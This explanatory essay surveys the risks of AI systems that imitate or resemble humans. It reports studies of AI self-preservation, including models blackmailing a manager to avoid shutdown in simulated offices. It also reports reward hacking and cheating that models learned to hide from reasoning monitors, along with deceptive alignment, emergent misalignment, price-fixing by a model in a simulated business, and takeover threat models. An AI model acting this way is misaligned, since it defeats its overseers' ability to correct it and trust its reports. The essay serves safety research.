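- The character destiny argument (Gwern Branwen, 2022) is that a text imitator might decide it is writing the origin story of a superintelligent AI, then act out the plot. They reply that human authors don't know how to take over the real world, so a faithful imitation of their stories wouldn't contain a working plan.
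- The rational subroutine argument (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2023) is that a system able to simulate human planning must contain a planner, which might discover that control over people serves its ends. They reply that working out a plan is different from carrying it out.

Some of these critics are less confident than the list suggests. Christiano thinks his argument is possibly correct, and Branwen thinks his scenario is only plausible enough to discuss.

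### The attention director

Yudkowsky's earlier argument, from 2008, has five steps:

1. To imitate people, a system has to predict what they would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to pay attention to and what to think about.
3. Some part of the system must make those decisions with a goal, which is an accurate prediction.
4. Most goals are easiest to achieve with complete control over humanity and its resources.
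5. That part of the system will recognise this and seek control.

Cohen and Hutter reject the last two steps. Predicting someone's next action is a short-term goal, they argue, and world domination is a better strategy for long-term ones. Their main reply is that, to plan, the attention director would need a model of the consequences of its actions, and it would favour the simplest one that fits its experience. In a simple model, its choices affect only the calculation that produces the next prediction. In a more complicated one, they also affect a physical computer on Earth and, through it, the outside world. Both models fit equally well, because the director's choices have never visibly affected anything outside before the calculation finished. It would therefore use the simple model and have no reason to look for a way out.

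Cohen and Hutter argue that planning makes the model more complicated, even if a good predictor of people must already understand the Earth, including the computer it runs on. A planner has to compare actions it will never take. A description of the Earth covers what the computer actually does, but not what would follow if the planner set it to do something else, so the model needs extra information about those consequences.

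This is a good reply if the director cares only about the current prediction. But a director whose goal covers many predictions could score just as well in training, and it might choose early outputs that make later ones easier to predict. When a model works as an agent, its outputs also change what it sees next, so it has plenty of evidence that they affect the world. The imitator's safety then depends on how short-sighted its internal goals are, which nobody can yet reliably check in a large model.

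### The hidden planner

The deceptive alignment argument comes from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Applied to imitation, it starts with a network that contains a planner with its own goal. The planner understands that it is running on a computer and that training will alter it whenever the network predicts badly. It therefore lets the network imitate people well until training ends, then seizes control.

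Cohen and Hutter point out that the 2019 paper claimed only that deceptive alignment might happen, and that its examples involve reinforcement learning. They then give two reasons to doubt the argument when it is applied to imitation.

Their first reason is that the planner doesn't need the beliefs that the story gives it. Training favours a planner only because it helps with the current prediction, and it could still do that if it represented the world as ending when the calculation ends. It also wouldn't need any view about which part of the world is "itself".

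The other reason is that training should remove the planner. Some component of the network must work out what a human would do, and during training the planner only approves that component's answer. The network would predict just as well without this approval. Each round of training adjusts the network to predict better, so it should gradually repurpose the planner's parameters for more useful work. The planner can't prevent this, because its only safe option is to keep approving.

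Cohen and Hutter admit that this argument isn't conclusive. It is weaker if the planner and the imitating component share parameters, and language models reuse the same parameters at every position in a text. They expect training to specialise shared parameters too, just as a network that recognises both pictures and sounds would get worse at sounds if trained only on pictures. But they don't estimate how long this would take. A planner that always approves the right answer causes no errors, so the pressure to remove it could be weak.

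The argument still makes a hidden planner look less likely in a pure imitator than in a system that learned by pursuing rewards. Hubinger seems to accept something similar. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), he, Jermyn and colleagues describe predictive models as the easiest case they know of for getting a system to adopt the goal it was meant to learn.

### Nobody has had this much power

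No human has taken control of humanity, mostly because nobody has ever been able to. The records an imitator learns from therefore contain no examples of what people do with that ability. The nearest examples are dictators, whose behavior gives little reason to expect restraint from a machine that imitates humans.

Cohen and Hutter's claim that few people would accept extinction is more plausible. But a permanent worldwide tyranny would also be an existential catastrophe, and someone could reject extinction and still want to be a tyrant, since a tyrant needs living subjects. Suppose one person in 100 would take absolute power given a safe opportunity. If 100 systems each imitate a different person chosen at random, the chance that at least one would take it is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Developers could instead run 100 copies of a system that imitates one carefully chosen person, but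 if they chose badly, every copy would have the same flaw.

A faithful imitator should copy human limits as well as human motives, and an ordinary person could not conquer the world even if they wanted to. This protection weakens once developers run many imitators together. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn that a system which only imitated human goals and ways of thinking could still surpass people by running many copies in parallel that exchange information very quickly. Ordinary human moral flaws could then be a serious danger. Michael Cohen is an author of both papers, and the two are compatible because each copy could be a good imitation of a person while the group did things that no person could.

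Another worry, raised by Hubinger and colleagues, is that a predictive model could imitate a malign AI without its users realising. Suppose a model predicts that AI systems will write 1 per cent of research papers in some future year, but estimates that an AI-written paper is 200 times as likely as a human-written one to contain a particular brilliant result. If someone asks it to continue a paper that announces the result, it should put the chance that an AI is the author at about 67 per cent (2/2.99). Its continuation would then imitate that AI, including any harmful aims the model predicts the AI would have.

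Even a perfectly safe imitator might not make the world safe, because other developers could build something stronger. AlphaGo Zero, a program from DeepMind, learned the board game Go in 2017 by playing against itself, without any human games. It won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A program that only imitated people would not have been trained to play better than they do. Cohen and Hutter don't claim otherwise, and they want regulators to restrict long-term planning agents and treat imitators more leniently, which would help only if the restrictions worked.

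### Adding reward to imitation

Developers usually combine imitation with reward by using reinforcement learning on a pre-trained model. They penalize the agent for drifting too far from the original model, hoping that it will gain skill without doing anything that the people it learned from would never do.

If π is the agent's way of acting and β is that of the original model, the KL divergence between them is

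KL(π ‖ β) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/β(a)).

The sum covers every sequence of actions *a*, and π(a) and β(a) are the probabilities that the agent and the original model give to that sequence. Developers commonly train the agent to maximise its expected reward minus λ × KL(π ‖ β), where a larger λ keeps it closer to the original model. If the agent might take an action to which the original model gives zero probability, the divergence is infinite.

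Kwa and colleagues showed that this penalty can fail when errors in the reward have heavy tails. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) identifies a different problem, which arises because β only predicts what people would do.

If an engineer would never disable a certain alarm, a model trained on her behaviour might still assign a probability of 1 in 1,000 to her doing so, which is an excellent prediction. An agent that is certain to disable the alarm has an infinite divergence from the engineer, but its divergence from the model is only log 1,000, or about 6.9. A limit of 7 on divergence from the model would therefore allow the agent to disable the alarm.

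The theorem shows that even an ideal predictor has this problem. The predictor considers every hypothesis about human behaviour that a computer could run, and gives more starting weight to those with shorter programs, halving the weight for each extra bit. For every hypothesis that fits the human data, there is a slightly longer one that predicts people will behave the same way until some event that has never happened before, and then do whatever earns nearly the maximum reward. Both have made the same predictions so far, so no amount of past data can distinguish them.

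If the second hypothesis takes 20 more bits to write down, its weight is at least about a millionth of the first one's. An agent could then wait for the unprecedented event and switch to pursuing reward, with a total divergence of no more than about 14 (20 × log 2). The total stays within this limit however long the agent pursues reward, because the predictor learns to assign the new behaviour a high probability. This is dangerous if the best way to earn reward is to take control of the reward system and stop people from interfering.

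Collecting more data barely helps, because the simplest event missing from the record of human behaviour becomes more complicated only extremely slowly as the record grows. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite their developers' enormous data sets.

They also tested the idea on a language model, Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation with a student and earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. The researchers capped the agent's total divergence from the original model at 10 or 20. With a limit of 20, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. The scoring program rated the student's silence as neutral, so each silent exchange reliably earned half a mark. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it rated the original model's teaching better than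 the limit-20 agent's 89 per cent of the time.

Even with a limit of 10, the agent gave many empty replies. That limit allows behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under the original model, and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations contains so many empty replies. The agent had amplified a simple behaviour that the original model had failed to rule out.

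Staying rudely silent is far less serious than seizing control, and the experiment does not test the claim that the highest-reward behaviour is usually simple. Real language models also aren't ideal predictors. But the result undermines the inference that if the original model imitates people safely, an agent that stays close to it is also safe.

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". Their imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person it imitates and assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. Suppose it is imitating an engineer who, under one hypothesis, has a 70 per cent chance of repairing a machine and a 30 per cent chance of replacing it, and under another has a 50 per cent chance of each. The imitator repairs the machine with a probability of 50 per cent and replaces it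 with a probability of 30 per cent. The remaining 20 per cent is the chance that it asks a human for help.

If even one plausible hypothesis rules out disabling the alarm, the imitator rules it out too. Cohen and colleagues can make it very likely that the set contains the correct hypothesis. When it does, staying close to this imitator is at least as strict as staying close to the person. They also prove that requests for help become rare over time. But nobody knows how to build a practical version, so they couldn't test it. They also accept that avoiding radically inhuman behaviour could limit how capable the agent becomes.

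### Keeping models of humans out

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggest nearly the opposite approach. They want more research on powerful AI that doesn't model people at all, whether to imitate them or to learn what they approve of.

Their main reason is that people have to judge what the system produces. Suppose it designs a transport network for a new city, and the plans look good to human inspectors. If the system knows about transport but little about people, the plans probably are good. But if it has also learned what people approve of, it may have found bad plans that appeal to them. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exams instead of the subject. The student's marks go up, but they become a worse measure of what the student knows.

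A system that knew little about people would also do less damage if something went wrong. An accurate model of human psychology makes it easier to manipulate people or hide things from them. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of a system's goal, the result is much worse when the goal describes what humans value than when it describes how to solve abstract puzzles. And a detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer.

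Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that manipulation is a concern, but objects that avoiding human models would rule out a valuable kind of oversight. People can reward a system for its results, such as a correct answer in physics, without teaching it much about themselves. If they also correct how it reasons, they reveal a lot about how they think. Shah believes feedback on reasoning could make systems much safer, and he sees few plausible ways to succeed without it. He would still prefer developers to apply AI to physics and engineering before sales and marketing.

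Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), uses AI to help humans oversee sufficiently powerful systems. This still requires modelling humans, because an AI overseer has to predict what people would object to.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge most of the practical difficulties. Useful tasks are hard to specify without referring to what people want, and even a puzzle contains clues about its author. They conclude that developers should model people very well or not at all. The choice now looks harder than it did in 2019, since the leading general systems learn from human text first. Their proposal is more realistic for specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which can be very useful while knowing almost nothing about people.

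### Explaining people without imitating them

Bengio and his co-authors propose a "Scientist AI" that would know a great deal about people without acting like a person. It would consist of a world model that produces theories to explain the data and an inference machine that uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. If someone asked it about a lie, it would explain why a person might tell that lie, whereas an imitator might tell the lie itself.

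In an overview of the project, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", meaning what a system can do in the world. They want to increase intelligence and limit the other two. One precaution is to ask the system for predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. It would then have nothing to gain by, for example, publishing an election forecast that changes the result.

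Bengio and colleagues expect people to use Scientist AI for scientific research, for work on safer AI, and as a check on ordinary agents. As a check, it would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high. The threshold would have to be very strict. If the threshold allowed actions with up to a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, an agent that took a million such actions a day could cause serious harm once a day on average.

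In mid-2026, LawZero, the non-profit organisation developing Scientist AI, published a more formal safety argument. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) calls a predictor honest if its answers depend only on its data, its starting assumptions and the theories it can consider, and not on their consequences. An honest predictor can still be wrong if it has too little data, poor assumptions or too little computing power. Honesty would therefore remove one reason for a system to mislead people about a dangerous action, but the system could still fail to recognise the danger.

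Someone who wanted to seize power could also ask Scientist AI which of 1,000 strategies was most likely to work, then carry it out. Scientist AI is therefore a possible solution to misalignment, but much less of one to misuse or concentration of power. It is also unfinished. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical framework on 2 July, and later that month LawZero accepted computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA to train and evaluate the core components.

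### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation would be the most thorough form of imitation. An accurate emulation would work the way the person's brain does, so it wouldn't have to guess what the person would do in a new situation. A learned imitator does have to guess, and Cohen and colleagues' theorem relies on that weakness. The emulation's motives would also be familiar, and its developers could choose to emulate someone with a long record of kindness and good judgment.

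But the emulation would live in circumstances that no human has experienced. At 1,000 times human speed, it would do a year of thinking in under nine hours and a century of thinking in about 37 days. A person's good record over 50 years is weak evidence of what they would be like after several centuries, especially if they spent most of that time with copies of themselves.

Whoever controlled the computers would have enormous power over the emulations. They could copy the most obedient one a million times, which would suit a ruler who wanted soldiers that never refuse orders. They could try thousands of arguments on separate copies, erase the copies that refused and keep the one that agreed. They could also edit an emulation to weaken its sympathy or its doubts, but it would then no longer be a reliable copy of the original person. Even an unedited emulation would keep ordinary human vices,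 such as vanity and a desire for power.

Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* that before anyone emulates a whole brain, partial knowledge from emulation research might let engineers build AI that borrows some of the brain's methods without reproducing human motives.

Brain mapping is still a long way from covering a whole human brain. In October 2024, researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many. In April 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections, along with recordings of activity in many of its neurons. A human brain is more than a million times larger than that sample.

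In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems presented a simulated fly whose body responded to a model based on the wiring diagram of a fly's brain. But a simulation can move like a fly without copying everything a particular fly's brain does. A wiring diagram leaves out much of what determines how neurons behave, including the strength of many connections and how they change with experience. Researchers published a nearly complete diagram of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but nobody has yet built a simulation that reproduces all of the worm's behaviour. Advanced AI will probably arrive well before anyone can emulate a human.

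## Do the human traits of today's models make them safer or more dangerous?

Today's language models copy people much more loosely than a brain emulation would, but they still show human traits that nobody seems to have wanted. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. Claude models express distress when users keep asking for something harmful, although Anthropic knows of nothing in their training that would directly encourage this.

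A model with human faults should be easier to understand than an alien one, because people have long experience of those faults, but it would still have them.

### One character among many

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic explain these traits with the persona selection model. On this account, pre-training teaches a language model many characters, from honest experts to murderous robots, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the "Assistant" that answers users. Each training example works as evidence about the Assistant, making characters who would have given that response more probable and others less probable.

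Here is an invented example. Suppose a model starts with a 90 per cent probability that the Assistant is competent and well-meaning, 9 per cent that it is careless and 1 per cent that it is malicious. When a user asks for ordinary code, the competent character would include a security flaw 1 per cent of the time, the careless one 20 per cent and the malicious one 50 per cent. A single training example with such a flaw raises the probability of malice to

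(0.01 × 0.5)/(0.01 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.16.

A second example raises the probability to about 40 per cent. But if the user had asked for flawed code, all three characters would have supplied it about equally often, so the probabilities would hardly change. Anthropic compares the two cases to a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

After a dozen such examples, the calculation would make malice almost certain, but real models trained on thousands of them still give harmless answers most of the time. Anthropic itself thinks the evidence doesn't support the strictest version of the idea, in which training only updates probabilities.

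### Bad code and bad character

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw. (Fine-tuning is further training on a small, specialised set of examples.) The fine-tuned model gave malicious answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o never did. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

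Two comparisons suggest that the flaws alone did not cause the effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on this work, notes that it did not appear when the code was secure, or when the insecure code was presented as educational. A Claude model that Anthropic trained to cheat on coding tasks also went on to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, but it did neither when the training instructions had explicitly asked it to cheat.

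These results fit the persona selection model well, but the theory may be too flexible for that to be strong evidence. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so the theory could also have explained the result if the language model had stayed friendly. One reply is that many of the flaws in the training data look deliberate. Another is that the theory could less easily have explained the opposite result in some related experiments. In one, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, claiming for example that the United States had 38 states. Still, correct predictions made in advance would be better evidence than explanations of known results.

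In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the character inside the model. They work at OpenAI, so they could study GPT-4o directly. They first showed that training a model on bad advice in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance, has the same effect as training it on bad code. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o told someone who needed money quickly to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit money.

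They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which people can interpret. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training and strengthened each one to see how the model's answers changed. In ordinary text, the most influential feature responds mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it reduced misbehaviour in the retrained models.

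Several of the other influential features relate to sarcasm and satire, and strengthening the toxic persona feature made the model answer like a comically evil character. Some emergent misalignment may therefore be closer to parody than to malice. But a model that can act could still do harm while parodying a villain, for example by deleting someone's files.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar features in four open-weight models to a sample of one million web documents. The documents that best matched the features told stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model made as many as 62 per cent of its answers misaligned.

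Wang and colleagues also found that this kind of bad character is easy to remove. After training on only 120 examples of secure code, their misaligned model gave bad answers 0.1 per cent of the time. With 120 examples of good health advice instead, the rate was 0.5 per cent. But they warn that this doesn't show that light retraining would fix other kinds of misalignment. A model they trained to cheat on real coding tasks showed no broad misalignment on the usual questions, but it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

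### Stories about good and bad AI

If characters come from pre-training, a developer might improve the Assistant by changing what the model learns about AI during pre-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four models from scratch. The first learned from ordinary web text, and the second from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The training data for the other two included invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems always chose badly in the documents for one model and well in those for the other.

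The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving its developers. The invented documents covered situations like those in about two-thirds of the scenarios. Before post-training, the models chose the misaligned option this often:

| Training text | Scenarios like those in the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
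| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect, and that effect carried over to new scenarios. The extra bad examples had a small effect that didn't carry over. A model that picked at random would score 50 per cent, so scores of 45 and 51 per cent may reflect weak preferences more than a villainous character the model has learned.

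Part of the benefit survived post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model with extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may more easily correct bad behaviour that a model has already learned to represent. If so, developers would do better to add stories about good robots than to remove every story about evil ones.

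The good examples did not protect the models from emergent misalignment. The models were far smaller than the leading ones, and the researchers did not apply the heavy reinforcement learning that large developers now use. The models only had to choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task. The experiment shows that text about AI can shape a model's choices, but not how large the effect is in a model like Claude or GPT-6 Astra.

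### Blackmail in a simulated office

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 leading models from several companies as email agents in simulated businesses. In one scenario, The Decoder reports, a model learned that a manager was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Without being told to do anything malicious, Claude Opus 4 drafted an email threatening to reveal the affair unless he stopped the shutdown.

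In the best-known version, the model also had a goal that its replacement would not share. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs. The rate was about 80 per cent for three other companies' models, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-R1.

These rates can't predict how often a model would blackmail a real manager, because Anthropic deliberately left the models no harmless way to achieve their goals. It also acknowledged that it had put the important facts unusually close together, which might have encouraged the models to use them. Models learn from thousands of thrillers, in which an affair mentioned early usually matters later.

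Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was in a test. This makes it less likely that the model was simply giving the testers what they wanted. But the comparison doesn't rule that out, because a model can write "this is real" just because a character in the story would think so.

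Anthropic later decided that the behaviour came mainly from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). Another explanation, from the theory of instrumental goals, is that a model with a task to finish has a reason to avoid being replaced. Both could be true, since a model could try to avoid replacement in order to finish its task, using methods it learned from fiction.

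The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on this blackmail evaluation. That score alone proves little about a model's alignment, because a model can be trained on the test's own kind of prompt. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that training on prompts very similar to the test greatly reduced blackmail but did not improve results on a separate alignment assessment. Anthropic points out that such training is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

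Other training did improve behaviour more widely, even though it looked nothing like the tests. Anthropic used fictional stories about admirable AI systems and documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's description of the character Claude should have. It got the best results when it taught Claude to explain why some actions are better than others, or gave it a richer description of that character. This supports the persona account, but it doesn't prove that science fiction caused the blackmail, since a good example can improve a person's behaviour whatever made it bad.

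### Familiar motives

Anthropic expects dangerous behaviour in a persona-like model to come from traits such as ambition, megalomania, paranoia or resentment. It sees this as a reason for some optimism, because inspectors would know what to look for and could find thousands of examples of each trait in human writing.

Researchers can already look for some of these traits inside a model. Claude Opus 4.5 has a feature that becomes active both when the model fails to reveal something it knows and when it processes stories about people who conceal their thoughts. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, before ordinary tests detected any misalignment. But researchers may be finding the features that are easiest to interpret and missing stranger ones.

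Human writing also contains many decent people. *The Assistant Axis* identifies a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how closely they keep to the Assistant's character. In models that have only been pre-trained, the same direction already promotes helpful human types such as consultants and coaches. Developers therefore don't have to build a well-behaved character from scratch.

But post-training ties a model to this character only loosely. A model can drift into harmful or bizarre behaviour, most often when a user is emotionally vulnerable or asks it to reflect on its own workings. People are also most likely to confide in it during these conversations. The researchers could reduce the drift by keeping the model's activity within a fixed range along this direction.

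A model can also behave badly in an ordinary human way. Claude Opus 4.6, told to maximise profits in a simulated business, colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied to suppliers in negotiations. Any competition lawyer would recognise this behaviour, but recognising a motive doesn't stop anyone from acting on it.

For current models, human traits probably do more good than harm. Developers can inspect and retrain the models, and both are easier when the faults are familiar. The benefit would be much smaller in a system that could do serious damage before anyone had time to inspect it.

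### Is there anything behind the character?

All of this assumes that the Assistant's character explains most of what a chatbot does. Some people instead picture the underlying model as a "shoggoth", a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, wearing a friendly mask. On this view, the model has its own aims and plays the Assistant only while that serves them, so the character's good behavior would be no evidence that the model is safe.

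At the other extreme, the model is like an operating system, and the Assistant is like a person in a simulation running on it. The model has no aims, so making the Assistant good would be enough to make the system safe.

Anthropic also describes an intermediate possibility, in which post-training creates a simple mechanism that switches between characters. Suppose developers train a model to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a character who lies about them. Or it could usually play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever someone mentions those Olympics. The switching would deceive users even though neither character lied, and an inspector searching for signs of lying might find none.

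Trained chatbots show little sign of a shoggoth, a hidden agent with its own plans, outside their usual conversations. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the formatting that marks a user's message. The model treated the request as a fragment of a computer file and continued the file, much as a model without post-training might. A hidden agent would have had little reason either to do this or to avoid it.

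Another test counts against the view that the model is a pure operating system. Anthropic wrote a message in which a user promises to flip a coin. If it lands heads, Claude gets a probability puzzle, and if tails, a request to help poison a city's water supply. The message stops just before the result, and the model has to continue the user's words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 variants, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task Claude prefers, while the version without post-training was usually close to even.

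The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. The model might have acquired those preferences itself, or the Assistant's traits might have affected the other characters the model plays. Anthropic doesn't think the evidence settles which explanation is right.

### Does more reinforcement learning make models less human?

Reinforcement learning made AlphaGo Zero skilled at Go without giving it any human character. The more reinforcement learning developers apply to a language model, the less the model may resemble anyone in its pre-training text. Training could also keep the Assistant's human-like character but gradually change it, for example by broadening what the Assistant counts as honest until honesty no longer hinders it in finishing a task.

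So far the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's impression is that the persona selection model did not become a worse guide to its models' behaviour during 2025, even though post-training grew that year. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can bring out a human-like character. When they rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for incorrect answers, it sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning.

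One of the main questions is whether developers will still be able to read models' written reasoning. Many models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers check these steps for signs of trouble, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did. If a model treats the steps as the Assistant's thoughts, they should stay readable, because characters in human writing think in human language. If it treats them only as rough work towards a reward, training could turn them into a code that only the model can follow. Anthropic doesn't know which description is more accurate.

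There are some warning signs that models' written reasoning may not remain a reliable safeguard. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published excerpts of reasoning in which o3, a model trained with heavy reinforcement learning, used ordinary English words in ways that were hard to interpret. Reasoning can also be readable but misleading. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2025 that a model that cheated on coding tasks often wrote down its plan to cheat. When they penalised it for such thoughts, it learned to cheat without mentioning the plan. Developers who want to keep this safeguard therefore have a reason not to train models to have innocent-looking thoughts.

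### Training a model to deny feelings

A company might want its chatbot to say that it has no feelings, so that users don't grow too attached to it. The persona selection model predicts that this could backfire. If a warm colleague insisted that she had no emotions, most people would suspect her of hiding them. A model trained to talk this way might likewise shift towards a character who conceals things, and the concealment could spread to other subjects. Training a chatbot to be cheerful however badly users treat it could have the same effect.

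Anthropic applies the same reasoning to secret instructions. A model can decline to disclose its instructions without lying, but it lies if it says it has none. Training a model to deny having instructions might therefore produce a less honest character.

Anthropic also says that a language model might represent a human-like Assistant as believing that its developers have mistreated it, and that the Assistant might then take revenge by sabotaging their work. The company therefore recommends treating the Assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does. In Anthropic's experience, Claude Opus 4.6 does not express resentment towards the company, though it has expressed discomfort with being a commercial product.

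The claim about denied feelings is a prediction, and Anthropic cites no experiment that tests it directly. It could easily be wrong, because human writing also contains robots and computers that truthfully say they feel nothing, and a model might draw on those characters without becoming less honest. Researchers could test the claim by training one copy of a model to deny having feelings and another to say that nobody knows whether it has them, then comparing how often the two lie about unrelated things.

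Saying that nobody knows would at least be accurate, but Anthropic isn't sure that this scripted answer is safe either, because few characters in human writing talk that way. Anthropic suggests first teaching the model that developers train AI systems to give this answer, and why.

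## How do the two groups of risks compare in size, likelihood and evidence?

The dangers that come from an AI's capability could do more damage than those that come from its resemblance to humans. An AI that took over the world, for example, would do far more harm than a chatbot that lied about its feelings, but the chatbot would be much easier to build by accident. The dangers of resemblance are also better documented, because many of them have already happened.

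### Seven dangers side by side

The second column of this table shows whether each danger needs AI more capable than today's. The third shows whether the danger would disappear if engineers removed the machine's human resemblance but kept its abilities.

| Danger | Needs more capability? | Needs resemblance? | Who suffers | How fast | Reversible? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | For a takeover, yes | No | Possibly everyone | Days for the 2026 incidents, unknown for a takeover | Incidents yes, a takeover perhaps never | Theory, simulations, real incidents |
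| Misuse | Not for cyberattacks, probably for new biological weapons | No | Anyone an attacker can reach | Hours to months | Damage to computers yes, deaths no | One laboratory trial, network tests, some real attacks |
| Concentration of power | Yes | Only in role | Whole populations | Days for a coup, years for a slow takeover | Very hard | History, argument, one legal dispute |
| Replacement | For most jobs, yes | Only in role | Workers, perhaps young ones first | Years | Partly, while workers can still vote and strike | Payroll and hiring records, with disputed causes |
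| Attachment and misplaced trust | No | Attachment yes, trust mostly needs fluent conversation | Users | Minutes for bad advice, months for dependence | Usually, but not after a suicide | Experiments, surveys, lawsuits |
| Impersonation | No | Yes | Fraud victims, then honest strangers | Minutes | Money sometimes, trust slowly | Experiments, crime reports |
| Error about moral status | Nobody knows | Only for wrongly granting it | People and animals, or the machines | Years | Laws yes, suffering no | Philosophical argument, surveys |

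If machines did not resemble humans, people would be less likely to grant rights to a machine that feels nothing, but more likely to overlook one that can suffer.

More capable AI can worsen dangers that today's AI already poses. Current systems can impersonate a finance director, for example, and a more capable one could impersonate the whole finance department for a month.

The evidence differs partly because of how often each harm can happen. Police can count frauds, and researchers can compare thousands of people who took bad advice. Human extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to record it, so the lack of past cases is weak evidence about how likely it is.

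AI researchers seem to worry more about some dangers of resemblance than about misalignment. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on the latest survey by AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016. About 83 per cent thought that AI making it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 per cent thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. But the answers don't show whether a scenario is concerning because it is likely or because it would be disastrous. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about the same question in an earlier round.

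### What people have estimated

The best-known estimates of catastrophe come from AI Impacts and a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The tournament brought together experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

| Who answered | Event | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
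| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI advances cause the same outcome, with no time limit | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes the death of over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
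| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes the death of over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% |

AI Impacts asked about "disempowerment" as well as extinction, so its figures are not estimates of how likely everyone is to die.

The median on its main question doubled between 2023 and December 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent once slightly more than half of respondents answer at least 10. In the latest round, 51 per cent of respondents across the three versions of the question gave an answer of at least 10 per cent.

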